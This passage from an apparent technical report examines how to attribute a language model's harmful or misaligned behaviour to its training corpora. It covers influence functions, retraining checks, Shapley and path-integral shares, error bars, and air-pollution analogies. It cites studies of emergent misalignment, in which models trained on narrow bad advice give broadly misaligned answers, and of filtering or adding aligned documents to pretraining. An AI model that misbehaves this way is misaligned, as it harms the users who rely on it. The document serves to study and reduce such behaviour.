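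This prediction uses linear approximations of how the trained parameters depend on the document's weight and how the behaviour depends on the parameters. The formula is exact only for a vanishingly small change in weight.

The measure of behaviour must also vary smoothly with the model's parameters, and a count of harmful replies does not. Paulo and colleagues therefore sample ten replies to each test prompt, have a judge model score them, and weight the gradient of each reply's probability by its score.

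The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also compress the gradients. They scored 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. After about 72 hours of preparation, they could score all the examples against 1,000 replies in under eight minutes. They have not tested the method on a full pretraining corpus.

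### What a corpus total means

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents cancel out, so the corpus totals add up to zero rather than to the harm rate. (Doubling every document's weight would not change the best parameters.) A positive total therefore means only that the corpus makes the model more harmful than the mixture as a whole does, and it can't be read as the corpus's share of the harm rate.

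In the earlier example, models trained only on web pages have a harm rate of 10%, models trained only on a forum archive have a rate of 30%, and an equal mixture gives 20%. An exact influence calculation would give the forum a total of +5 points and the web pages −5. Removing the forum would lower the rate by 10 points, because web pages would then make up the whole mixture. When a mixture's harm rate is the weighted average of its corpora's rates, the true effect of removing a corpus with mixture weight w is its total divided by 1 − w. The difference hardly matters for a corpus with a weight of 2%, but for a web crawl with a weight of 75% the true effect is four times the total.

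Errors in the scores can also accumulate. Suppose each of a million documents adds one millionth of a percentage point to the harm rate, for a total of one point. If each score has an independent random error ten times that size, the errors mostly cancel and the total has a standard error of 0.01 points. But if every score is too high by two millionths of a point, the total comes out as three points.

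Redundancy produces an error of this kind. Suppose m documents in a large mixture teach the same harmful habit, and the harm rate in per cent is

20 × (1 − 2^(−m/100)).

With 500 documents, the rate is 19.4%. Removing any one of them lowers it by about 0.004 points, and the 500 scores add up to 2.2 points. Removing all 500 would lower the rate by 19.4 points, about nine times that sum, even though each score is accurate.

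Redundancy also makes the relevant documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents stating a fact above all others. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the proportion of these documents recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely.

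Part of the problem is that the evidence for a fact sits in a few words, while most methods average over the whole document. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. This factor is only 0.01 when p is 0.99. In one test, removing the factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the recovered proportion from 0.01 to 1.00. These changes make documents easier to find, but the result doesn't show that the documents' scores would add up to the effect of removing those documents.

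### Checking scores against retrained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate document effects by retraining. The researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula such as

output ≈ b + Σ τₘ, adding over the documents m in the subset,

where τₘ is the estimated effect of including document m and b is a constant. This resembles regressing harm rates on mixture weights, but with a coefficient for every document instead of every corpus. It needs far too many training runs for a large model.

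The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same idea to test cheaper methods. Li and colleagues calculated it for GPT-2 in four steps:

1. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data.
2. They trained five models on each subset and averaged their losses on each test passage.
3. They predicted the result for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its documents.
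4. They calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

The gradient methods LoRIF and EK-FAC scored 0.34 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Ranking documents by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the test passage scored 0.01. The gradient methods capture some real effect but leave most of the variation unexplained.

Even a high score would be weak evidence that the corpus totals are accurate. All the subsets are the same size, so an error that raised every document's score equally would raise every prediction equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The same error would inflate the total of a large corpus much more than that of a small one. The amount of any one corpus also barely varies between random halves. If a corpus has 10,000 documents, nearly every subset will contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them,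 so the test never comes close to removing the corpus.

### Removing groups

For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues also deleted the passages with the highest or lowest scores from GPT-2's 232,585 training passages and retrained the model. The table shows the resulting change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Training passages removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
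|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The last column is the better evidence. Deleting data also shortened training, which could explain some of the damage from removing high-scoring passages but would not normally improve predictions. The scores therefore identified passages that were making predictions worse. The researchers used the scores only to choose what to delete, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sums would have predicted the size of the changes. It also measured prediction rather than harm.

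*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates a group's effect without adding up scores. It starts with a trained image generator and uses unlearning, a short period of further training meant to undo the effect of one group of images. The group's score for a generated image is the difference between how well the original and altered models account for that image. To check the method, Murata and colleagues retrained a generator with one of ten classes of small pictures left out each time, and measured how often each method they compared picked the same most influential class as retraining did.

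| Method | Agreement with retraining | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning each class | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| Combined image scores (DAS) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Average visual similarity | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| Combined image scores (D-TRAK) | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| Combined image scores (TRAK) | 11.8% | 31 hours |

Guessing would score 10%, and retraining took 208 hours. Combining individual scores can work almost as well as unlearning or fail completely, depending on the scores. No method ranked all ten classes well, and average rank correlations were all below 0.27. In a harder test with 16 artistic styles, unlearning agreed with retraining 45.6% of the time, while visual similarity did so 33.8% of the time.

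Unlearning would be an attractive way to estimate a text corpus's impact if it reliably removed what a language model learned from that corpus. But Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that it can suppress a model's behaviour without removing it, since later training on unrelated facts can bring the behaviour back.

### Errors that depend on timing

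Influence functions use only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods instead trace a document's effect from the training step that used it through every later step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such estimates with the actual effect of leaving one example out of one step.

In one study, the largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. For GPT-2, correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate (which controls the size of each training step).

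The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. Scores for a corpus that appears early in pretraining are therefore likely to be less accurate than scores for one added at the end. Deng and colleagues tested single examples, so their results don't show whether the errors within a corpus would cancel or accumulate.

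### Ranking harmful examples

The best tests on harm use emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples misbehaves more widely. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then scored the examples, removed some and retrained the model. They repeated each filtering experiment with 12 combinations of starting values and data order.

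| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

The scores rank the examples well. The researchers divided the examples into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower. The ranking also measures something other than how harmful the advice looks, since removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

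Yet the same experiments show that a sum could be badly wrong. The original model gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, so the dataset added about 40 percentage points. If the examples contributed equally and their effects added up, removing a random 20% would cut the rate by 8 points, and training on a random 5% would add only 2. But removing 20% at random did almost nothing, and training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot capture interactions between examples.

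The scores also depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for bad advice about careers and education. A corpus total calculated on a small model may therefore not apply to a large one.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents "evil", rather than on a single reply. Influence on a single reply can reflect its incidental subject matter. For a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned privacy and free-speech law, ordinary influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. On four datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, removing the examples ranked highest by the concept-based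 method reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

Another test used OASST1, a real collection of conversations for training assistants. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The ranking came from a method that is much simpler than influence functions and about 20 times faster. It measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction. But this is a measure of a kind of resemblance, and the method sometimes failed entirely on a dataset of incorrect maths solutions, whose harmful effect had little to do with their content.

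### From persona features to documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for pretraining documents that might have taught models to act like villains. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features that grew stronger when a model became misaligned. Strengthening one such feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

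The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic political posts. This mix resembles the hypothetical "villain stories" factor and is hard to assign to a corpus in the same way. Villain and domination features were concentrated in a few topics, but for some rhetorical features no topic supplied more than 10% of the top documents.

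The evidence that these documents cause misalignment is much weaker. Vetter and colleagues trained models on versions of the documents that kept the original content and tone. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had another language model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Gemma 3 27B trained on these gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers and less than 10% incoherent ones. The same model gave 4.0% misaligned answers when trained on material based on random documents. Both the subject matter and the way the text is written or formatted therefore have some effect.

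Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. The models' pretraining data are secret, so they searched an open corpus as a proxy, and they could not afford to add or remove the documents during pretraining. Summing feature activations by corpus would therefore give another measure of each corpus's share of exposure, not its share of the harm.

### When to use a total

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should guide pretraining. They want researchers to use the scores to find properties of text that developers can test on new data, rather than to rank documents for a single model. They report no new experiments, and their main example is work on toxicity by Coalson and colleagues in 2025. In a small model, removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made perplexity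 21% worse. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

The harmful signal in that case was spread too unevenly for even a document total to be useful, and a corpus total would have hidden it further. Those tests used a single collection of web text, so it is unclear whether the same rule would work on another. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules found through attribution can't beat less compute-intensive ways of choosing data when both use the same total compute.

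A corpus total is most informative for a small change that affects every document in the corpus equally, such as lowering a forum archive's mixture weight from 2.0% to 1.9%. The straight-line approximation is reasonable for such a change, and positive and negative scores should cancel because the developer is reducing both kinds of document together. Shared errors are also less misleading when the corpora being compared appear at the same stage of training and have similar numbers of documents.

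The spread of scores within a corpus matters more when the developer can filter it. Suppose two corpora each total +2 points, but in one nearly every score is slightly positive, while in the other some documents total +12 and the rest total −10. Reducing the weight of either corpus by the same small percentage would have about the same effect. Filtering could lower the harm rate much more with the second corpus, but deleting that whole corpus would also remove the documents that were holding the rate down. The developer can use the scores to choose candidates for filtering, but has to retrain the model to find out how much the harm rate falls.

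## Why shares are not unique when corpora interact

Retraining can show a developer the effect of removing a corpus, but it can't determine each corpus's share of the harm. Corpora interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A developer who had trained a model on every possible combination of interacting corpora would still have to choose a rule for dividing the harm. Air-pollution scientists have worked through the same problem using simple examples in which every quantity is known.

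### Homes, farms and industry

Clappier and colleagues imagine a region with three sources of pollution. Homes emit 100 units of particles and 50 of nitrogen dioxide. Industry emits 100 units of particles and 50 of sulphur dioxide. Farms emit no particles, but they emit 150 units of ammonia, which reacts with the other two gases to form more particles. Each unit of nitrogen dioxide needs one unit of ammonia to form one unit of particles, and each unit of sulphur dioxide needs two. The 150 units of ammonia are just enough for both reactions.

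| Active sources | Particles |
|---|---|
| Homes | 100 |
| Farms | 0 |
| Industry | 100 |
| Homes and farms | 150 |
| Homes and industry | 200 |
| Farms and industry | 150 |
| All three | 300 |

One way to measure each source's effect is to start from clean air and add that source alone. This gives 100 for homes, 0 for farms and 100 for industry. The sum is 200, because it misses the 100 units that form when ammonia meets the other gases. The other way is to start from the present air and remove each source alone, which gives 150 for homes, 100 for farms and 150 for industry. The sum is 400, because it counts each of those 100 units twice, once for farms and once for the source of the other gas.

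To measure the interactions between sources, Clappier and colleagues use a method that Stein and Alpert published in 1993. For two sources A and B, when the air is otherwise clean, the interaction is

C(A and B) − C(A) − C(B),

where C is the amount of particles. For homes and farms this is 150 − 100 − 0 = 50. It is also 50 for farms and industry, and 0 for homes and industry. A further term covers anything that happens only when all three sources are present, which is also 0 here. The separate effects and the interactions now add up correctly: 200 + 50 + 50 = 300.

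If the analyst starts from the present air instead, the two interactions become −50 each, and 400 − 50 − 50 = 300. The chemistry is the same, but the sources seem to reinforce each other from one starting point and overlap from the other.

This accounting is exact, but it leaves 100 units that belong to pairs of sources. Atmospheric models can divide these units by tagging, which labels each source's emissions and follows them through the chemical reactions. Tagging splits each pair's units by mass. Nitrate makes up about 78% of the mass of ammonium nitrate, so tagging assigns homes 38.7 of the 50 units they form with farms, and farms the other 11.3. Sulphate makes up about 73% of the mass of ammonium sulphate, so it assigns industry 36.4 units and farms another 13.6.

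Mass is a reasonable basis for dividing air pollution. *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices* (Thunis, Clappier and Pirovano, 2020) defines a contribution as the mass of pollutant that passes from a source into the surrounding air. Analysts can also compare tagged contributions with the results of receptor models. Harmful replies, however, have no mass to trace back to a corpus. Splitting an interaction between two corpora by their token counts would resemble dividing pollution by mass, but it would only reintroduce their exposure shares.

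### Shapley's rule

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's gains among its members. To apply it here, the analyst adds the sources one at a time in every possible order, records how much each source raises the total when it joins, and averages the results. Of the six possible orders, farms come first in two and add nothing, come second in two and add 50, and come last in two and add 100, so their share is the average, 50. Homes and industry receive 125 each.

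| Method | Homes | Farms | Industry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each source alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Remove each source alone | 150 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Tagging by mass | 138.7 | 24.9 | 136.4 | 300 |
| Shapley's rule | 125 | 50 | 125 | 300 |

For n sources, the contribution of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every combination S of sources that excludes source i. Here s is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the total when only those sources are active. The formula splits each interaction equally among the sources involved.

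Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

1. The contributions add up to the total.
2. Two sources that have the same effect in every combination receive the same contribution.
3. A source that never changes the total receives nothing.
4. If an outcome is the sum of two others, each source's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two.

These conditions are attractive for dividing blame, but they do not determine how to list the sources. Shapley's rule splits the 50 units that homes and farms form together 25 to 25. If the analyst lists the farms as two sources instead of one, and each has enough ammonia to react with all the nitrogen dioxide, homes receive 33.3 units and the two farms 8.3 each, although the air is the same. Similarly, listing a web crawl as two corpora could raise a forum archive's share.

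Shapley's rule also requires an outcome for every combination of sources. Six corpora have 64 combinations, and 17 have 131,072. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) applies the rule to ten languages in a pretraining mixture, using models with 50 million parameters, but it measures loss, not harm.

One of the combinations contains no corpora, which is a problem for some harm tests. On the two-option test that Tice and colleagues use, an untrained model would score about five points worse than their unfiltered model, so the contributions of the unfiltered model's corpora would have to add up to about −5 points.

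### Dunker's path-integral method

Dunker (2015), in *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, divides the total by following a gradual change in emissions. Let λₘ be the fraction of source m's emissions that is present, from 0 to 1. The contribution of source m is

Sₘ = ∫ (∂c/∂λₘ) dλₘ,

where c is the concentration and the integral follows a chosen path from no emissions to full emissions. At each small step, the method credits a source with the change that its own emissions cause at that point. The contributions always add up to the total, but each path gives a different set of them.

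Suppose that a model's harm rate in percentage points is

h = 6F + 2N + 12FN,

where F and N are the fractions present of a forum archive and a collection of instructions. The last term is the interaction, which is large because an abusive reply often depends on what the model learned from both. With both corpora in full, the harm rate is 20%.

| Path, seen as a plan for removing the corpora | Forum archive | Instructions |
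|---|---|---|
| Forum first | 18 | 2 |
| Instructions first | 6 | 14 |
| Both at the same rate | 12 | 8 |

The forum's share of the harm is 90% on one path and 30% on another. Every path satisfies Shapley's first, third and fourth conditions. A path satisfies the second, equal treatment of similar sources, only if it treats those sources alike. The path in the last row does this, and in this example it gives the same shares as Shapley's rule.

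Dunker found similar reversals in a simplified model of urban ozone. When all emissions fell together, road vehicles were the largest contributor for most of the simulation. When organic compounds fell well before nitrogen oxides, industry was the largest contributor, and fuel combustion's contribution was negative throughout. Nitrogen oxides can either promote or suppress ozone, depending on how much of the organic compounds is present, so the order of the cuts changes the chemistry.

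Dunker compares this to heating a gas. The change in the gas's energy depends only on its initial and final states, but how much comes from heat and how much from mechanical work depends on the path between them. Choosing a specific plan for cutting emissions removes the ambiguity, but two developers with different plans would still report different contributions for the same model.

### Why a contribution is not a forecast

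If the farms in the first example closed, particles would fall by 100 units, but tagging attributes only 24.9 units to farms and Shapley's rule attributes 50. Closing both homes and farms would remove 200 units, but tagging attributes 163.6 units to the two combined and Shapley's rule attributes 175.

No formula that uses only the contributions can solve this. Suppose that in a second region homes emit 125 units of particles, farms 50 and industry 125, and nothing reacts. Shapley's rule gives the same contributions in both regions, but closing the farms removes 100 units in the first and 50 in the second, so any such formula must be wrong about at least one of them. With three sources, a forecaster needs to know the outcomes of seven combinations, and three contributions are not enough to determine them unless the interactions are zero.

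If the sources' effects add, then adding a source, removing it, tagging it and applying Shapley's rule all give the same number, so its contribution equals its impact. Forecasting a partial cut also requires the effect to be proportional to the amount removed. Clappier and colleagues point out that additivity and proportionality are separate tests. In their example, cutting any one source by a quarter has a quarter of the effect of removing it, even though the interactions are large. So a developer who varied only the forum archive and found that its effect was perfectly linear would not have ruled out an interaction with the rest of the mixture.

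The second test can fail too. In another version of the example, farms emit only 100 units of ammonia, which is too little for both reactions, and the total falls to about 267. Halving industry's emissions lowers that total by 42 units, and eliminating the other half lowers it by a further 75. The first cut has less effect because it frees ammonia to react with the nitrogen dioxide from homes. Thunis and colleagues call the change divided by the fraction cut the "potential impact". Here it is 83 for a cut of half and 117 for complete removal. Even a correctly measured impact therefore applies only to the size of cut tested.

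Dunker's method can produce a correct forecast when the path matches the planned change. In the forum example, deleting the forum would lower the harm rate by exactly the 18 points in the first row. But this figure is a forecast only because the analyst calculated an impact and reported it as a contribution. The 2 points for the instructions are also an impact, the effect of removing them after the forum. Removing them first would have an effect seven times as large.

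### Lewontin's objection

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) argues that we can't assign amounts to causes that interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin considers it absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

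Lewontin was writing about heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. He argued that dividing up the variation in a population is a different task from analysing what causes the trait. The result depends on which genes and environments the population contains, and it can't be used to predict what would happen in a new environment. He was replying to researchers who had taken a high heritability to mean that changing people's environment would have little effect.

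A similar mistake is possible with language models. Suppose an auditor compares four models, trained on neither the forum archive nor the instructions, on the archive alone, on the instructions alone, and on both. By the earlier formula, their harm rates are 0%, 6%, 2% and 20%, with a variance of 61. If every developer then included the instructions, only the models at 2% and 20% would remain, and the variance would rise to 81. Lewontin warns generally that eliminating one source of variation can increase the total variation. If every developer used the same amount of forum text, the forum would explain none of the variation, however much harm it caused.

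Choosing a more suitable set of models would not remove the problem. *Diversity and its causes*, a discussion of Lewontin's work, considers three distributions of genes and environments that could count as standard: a uniform one, one chosen to suit the researcher's interests, and the one that history produced. An auditor comparing released models is using the historical distribution, since developers chose the training mixtures for their own reasons.

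Lewontin allows one exception, when effects add or nearly add, but warns against assuming that they do just because the measured interaction is small. Studies that cover a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate the interaction over the full range. Experiments on training mixtures close to a developer's current one have the same weakness.

Shapley's rule produces definite amounts, but that does not refute Lewontin. Its equal split of an interaction is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that half of the nitrate really belongs to the farms. Parties who have agreed to share a cost may accept this convention, but it does not help a developer who wants to know what caused the harm.

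### Filtering and aligned documents together

Tice and colleagues provide a rare test of whether the effects of two changes to a training mixture add up. They trained models with AI discussion filtered out, with aligned documents added, or with both changes. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training and two predictions for the combination.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
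|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Both, as measured | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Both, predicted by adding percentage points | −4.6 | −12.0 |
| Both, predicted by adding log-odds | 5.3 | 2.6 |

On the matching questions, filtering alone lowers the rate by about 14 points and the documents alone lower it by about 36. Adding these effects predicts a rate of −4.6%, which is impossible. The actual rate with both is 4.2%, so the interaction is 8.8 points. Some interaction was inevitable on this scale, because the documents alone brought the rate down to 9.2%, and filtering could not remove another 14 points from that.

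Log-odds have no such floor. Filtering multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by 0.55, and the documents multiplied them by 0.125. The unfiltered model's odds were 0.81, so the two changes together should give odds of 0.81 × 0.55 × 0.125 = 0.056, or a rate of 5.3%. The measured rate was 4.2%, with a standard error of about one point, so the prediction was too high by little more than one standard error. On the held-out questions it was too low, again by little more than one standard error. These results give no clear evidence of an interaction in log-odds, though each rests on a single training run.

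The choice of scale can change the direction of an interaction. When the documents were present, filtering had a smaller effect on the matching questions in percentage points (5.0 instead of 13.8) but a slightly larger effect in odds (multiplying them by 0.43 instead of 0.55). Epidemiologists have a similar problem. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that two exposures may combine by addition, by multiplication or in some other way, and that researchers have found it difficult to establish which.

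A scale on which effects add lets an analyst predict the combined effect of changes tested separately, but it does not produce unique shares of the harm rate itself. The two changes together lowered the harm rate by 40.5 percentage points. Filtering accounts for 13.8 of these points if the analyst counts it first, 5.0 if second, and 9.4 by Shapley's rule.

A developer who already plans to add the documents needs only the second figure. Tice and colleagues judge that a gain of this size does not justify the complexity of large-scale filtering. The gain had largely disappeared after post-training. With no system prompt, the model with both filtering and the added documents made misaligned choices 15.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with only the documents.

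### Interaction between training stages

An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect will appear on any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones. Tice and colleagues found that adding misaligned documents throughout pretraining raised the misalignment rate by 6 points before post-training but lowered it by 8 points afterwards. The documents therefore have no single effect that an analyst could add to the effect of post-training.

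Askin and colleagues studied another interaction between stages, using artificial data that let them control everything a small model learned. Each task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labelled one aligned and the other misaligned, so the experiment concerns how behaviour spreads, not the content of harmful text. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then briefly trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. Finally, they measured how much more often it gave the misaligned answer in other domains.

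For the easiest task, the pretraining mixture hardly mattered. Misalignment in other domains increased by 15 to 18 percentage points whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7 points to about 15 over the same range. It also grew from 20% to 37% as a proportion of the misalignment in the domain used in the last stage of training, so it did not grow simply because that stage worked better.

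An analyst could try to divide the 15 points between the two stages by measuring each stage's impact. Leaving out the final training would prevent all 15, and using the pretraining mixture with the fewest misaligned answers would prevent about 8, so the impacts add up to 23. Counting what each stage added in order would bring the total back to 15, with all 15 points assigned to the final training because none of the spread existed before it. But a company that pretrains models for others to adapt can't control the final training, and assigning pretraining a contribution of zero would hide the fact that a different mixture could have halved the spread.

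## Putting error bars on a corpus's share

Estimating a corpus's share of the harm rate involves a series of measurements and choices. Each adds error, but published error bars often cover only one of these sources. Air-pollution scientists have three methods for estimating the uncertainty of a factor model, and analysts can adapt all three to corpora. These methods miss some kinds of error, so air-pollution scientists also test whole analyses on data with known answers.

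### Where the errors come from

Error begins with the choice of test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10% of 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of those the analyst cares about, the standard error of the harm rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points.

This formula counts every prompt as a separate question. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 180 prompts, but they are 30 questions in six wordings each. If a model always answered all six wordings alike, the 180 prompts would give no more information than 30, and at a harm rate of 10% the standard error would be 5.5 points instead of 2.2. Kaplan therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

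The judge that labels responses as harmful adds both noise and bias. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested models, which answer differently each time, so asking more questions helped more than using a better judge would have. But asking more questions does not reduce bias. If a judge misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, a true harm rate of 10% appears as 11.7%, and 2.7 of those points are harmless responses that an analyst would divide among the corpora. Bias distorts impacts less, because much of it cancels when the same judge scores the models trained with and without a corpus. If removing a corpus lowers the true rate from 10% to 7%, the measured fall is 2.6 points instead of 3.

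The next layer is the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training text. Two models trained on the same mixture with different seeds will have somewhat different harm rates. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 3 points for these rates.

| Design | Error from seeds | Error from prompts | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 1,000 prompts | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
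| One run, 10,000 prompts | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Four runs, 1,000 different prompts each | 1.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |

With one run, testing ten times as many prompts hardly helps. The problem is worse for an impact, which is a difference between two mixtures and so includes the seed error of both. Measuring an impact with a standard error of 1 point would take 18 runs of each mixture, even with unlimited prompts. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained cost an estimated $40,000 each. At about that price, the 36 runs would cost $1.4 million.

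Methods that infer shares from text can also err because the corpus profiles may be wrong. In the earlier example with web pages and code, the classifier gave "web" an average probability of 90% on known web pages, and the estimated web share was 80%. If that average were really 86% for the model's own web-like text, the web share would be 85%. Chemical mass balance (CMB) allows for random profile errors through effective variance, but LLMSurgeon has no equivalent. When the analyst also has to infer the profiles, many solutions may fit equally well, as in the example where a corpus's share of the most formal sample could be anything from 46% to 100%.

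The last source of uncertainty is the analyst's choice of formula and list of corpora. Paatero, Eberly and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions*, call the resulting mistakes modelling errors. They expect these errors to matter most in the largest data sets, because more data averages out random errors but not modelling errors. An auditor can have a language model write a million texts, so the random error in an exposure share may be tiny even when modelling errors make the share badly wrong.

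### What published error bars cover

Tice and colleagues' error bars for their misalignment rates cover only the variation across eight prompt formats. The choice of questions would add roughly another percentage point of uncertainty. The training seed would add an unknown amount, since the researchers trained each mixture only once because of the cost. They cite work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but that work did not use their new test.

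If the seed error were 3 points and the error from all other sources were about 1 point, each difference between two models would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 36-point fall from adding aligned documents would be eight standard errors, and the 14-point fall from filtering out discussion of AI would be three. The 6-point rise from adding misaligned documents would be only 1.3 standard errors. After post-training, the model trained on those documents throughout scored 8 points below the unfiltered model, which would be 1.8 standard errors. The finding that early exposure to bad behaviour can make a finished model safer is therefore much less secure than the finding that aligned documents help.

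Some comparisons have less seed error than others. The models that received synthetic documents only in midtraining or at the end started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered model, so the randomness of pretraining doesn't contribute to the differences among them.

Repeating runs is more practical in fine-tuning because the runs are much shorter. Paulo and colleagues ran each of their filtering experiments 12 times. Kaplan's null test compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any difference it finds is noise from sampling and judging. It cannot measure seed error, because both sets come from a single training run.

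### Bootstrap, displacement and their combination

The EPA's software for positive matrix factorization (PMF) includes three methods for estimating uncertainty. Two of them rely on Q, the weighted sum of squared errors that PMF minimises.

The bootstrap measures how much the answer depends on which samples the analyst happened to collect:

1. The program draws samples at random from the original data, with replacement, until it has a new data set of the same size. Some samples appear several times and others not at all.
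2. It runs PMF on the new data set.
3. It matches each new factor to the original factor whose contributions it most resembles, or leaves it unmatched if the correlation is too low.
4. It repeats this, often hundreds of times, and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of each profile entry.

The bootstrap captures random error even if the analyst has misjudged the overall size of the measurement errors. But it captures only part of the rotational ambiguity (the freedom to change the profiles without worsening the fit), because the program finds one solution for each new data set and doesn't search for others that fit equally well.

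Displacement explores those other solutions directly:

1. The program takes one entry in the profile table, such as the amount of copper in the soil factor, and raises it slightly.
2. It holds that entry fixed and refits everything else.
3. It keeps raising the entry until Q has grown by a set amount, often 4. The value at that point is the upper limit.
4. It finds the lower limit in the same way, then moves on to the next entry.

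In ordinary least squares with correct error estimates, a rise of 4 in Q corresponds to two standard errors. If the profiles can rotate freely, an entry may change a lot before Q rises at all, so displacement intervals capture rotational ambiguity. But they are too short if the analyst understated the measurement errors or if those errors are correlated.

Analysts can also use displacement to tell which kind of error dominates. Allowing Q to rise four times as much doubles the width of the interval if there is no rotational ambiguity, but hardly changes it if ambiguity dominates. Brown and colleagues found that the intervals for sulphate, chlorine and silicon doubled in the five-factor solution for Sacramento, while the interval for nitrate barely moved. More precise measurements would therefore narrow the first three intervals but do little for nitrate.

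The combined method applies displacement to each bootstrap data set, usually with smaller permitted rises in Q. Its interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits. This interval captures both random error and rotational ambiguity, and depends less on the stated measurement errors than displacement alone does. For a large data set with 30 chemicals and 10 factors, Paatero and colleagues estimate that the bootstrap takes about as long as 50 ordinary PMF runs, displacing every entry as long as 3,000, and combining the two as long as 150,000. Analysts therefore displace only a few important entries in the combined method.

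### How often the intervals were right

Paatero and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic air samples from four sources: soil, coal, sea salt and copper smelting. They knew the true profiles, so they could count how many intervals contained the true value. The table shows the results with realistic measurement errors for two separate sets of samples of each size.

| Method | 50 samples | 261 samples |
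|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 78% and 81% | 75% and 59% |
| Displacement | 95% and 100% | 92% and 89% |
| Combined | 97% and 98% | 91% and 83% |

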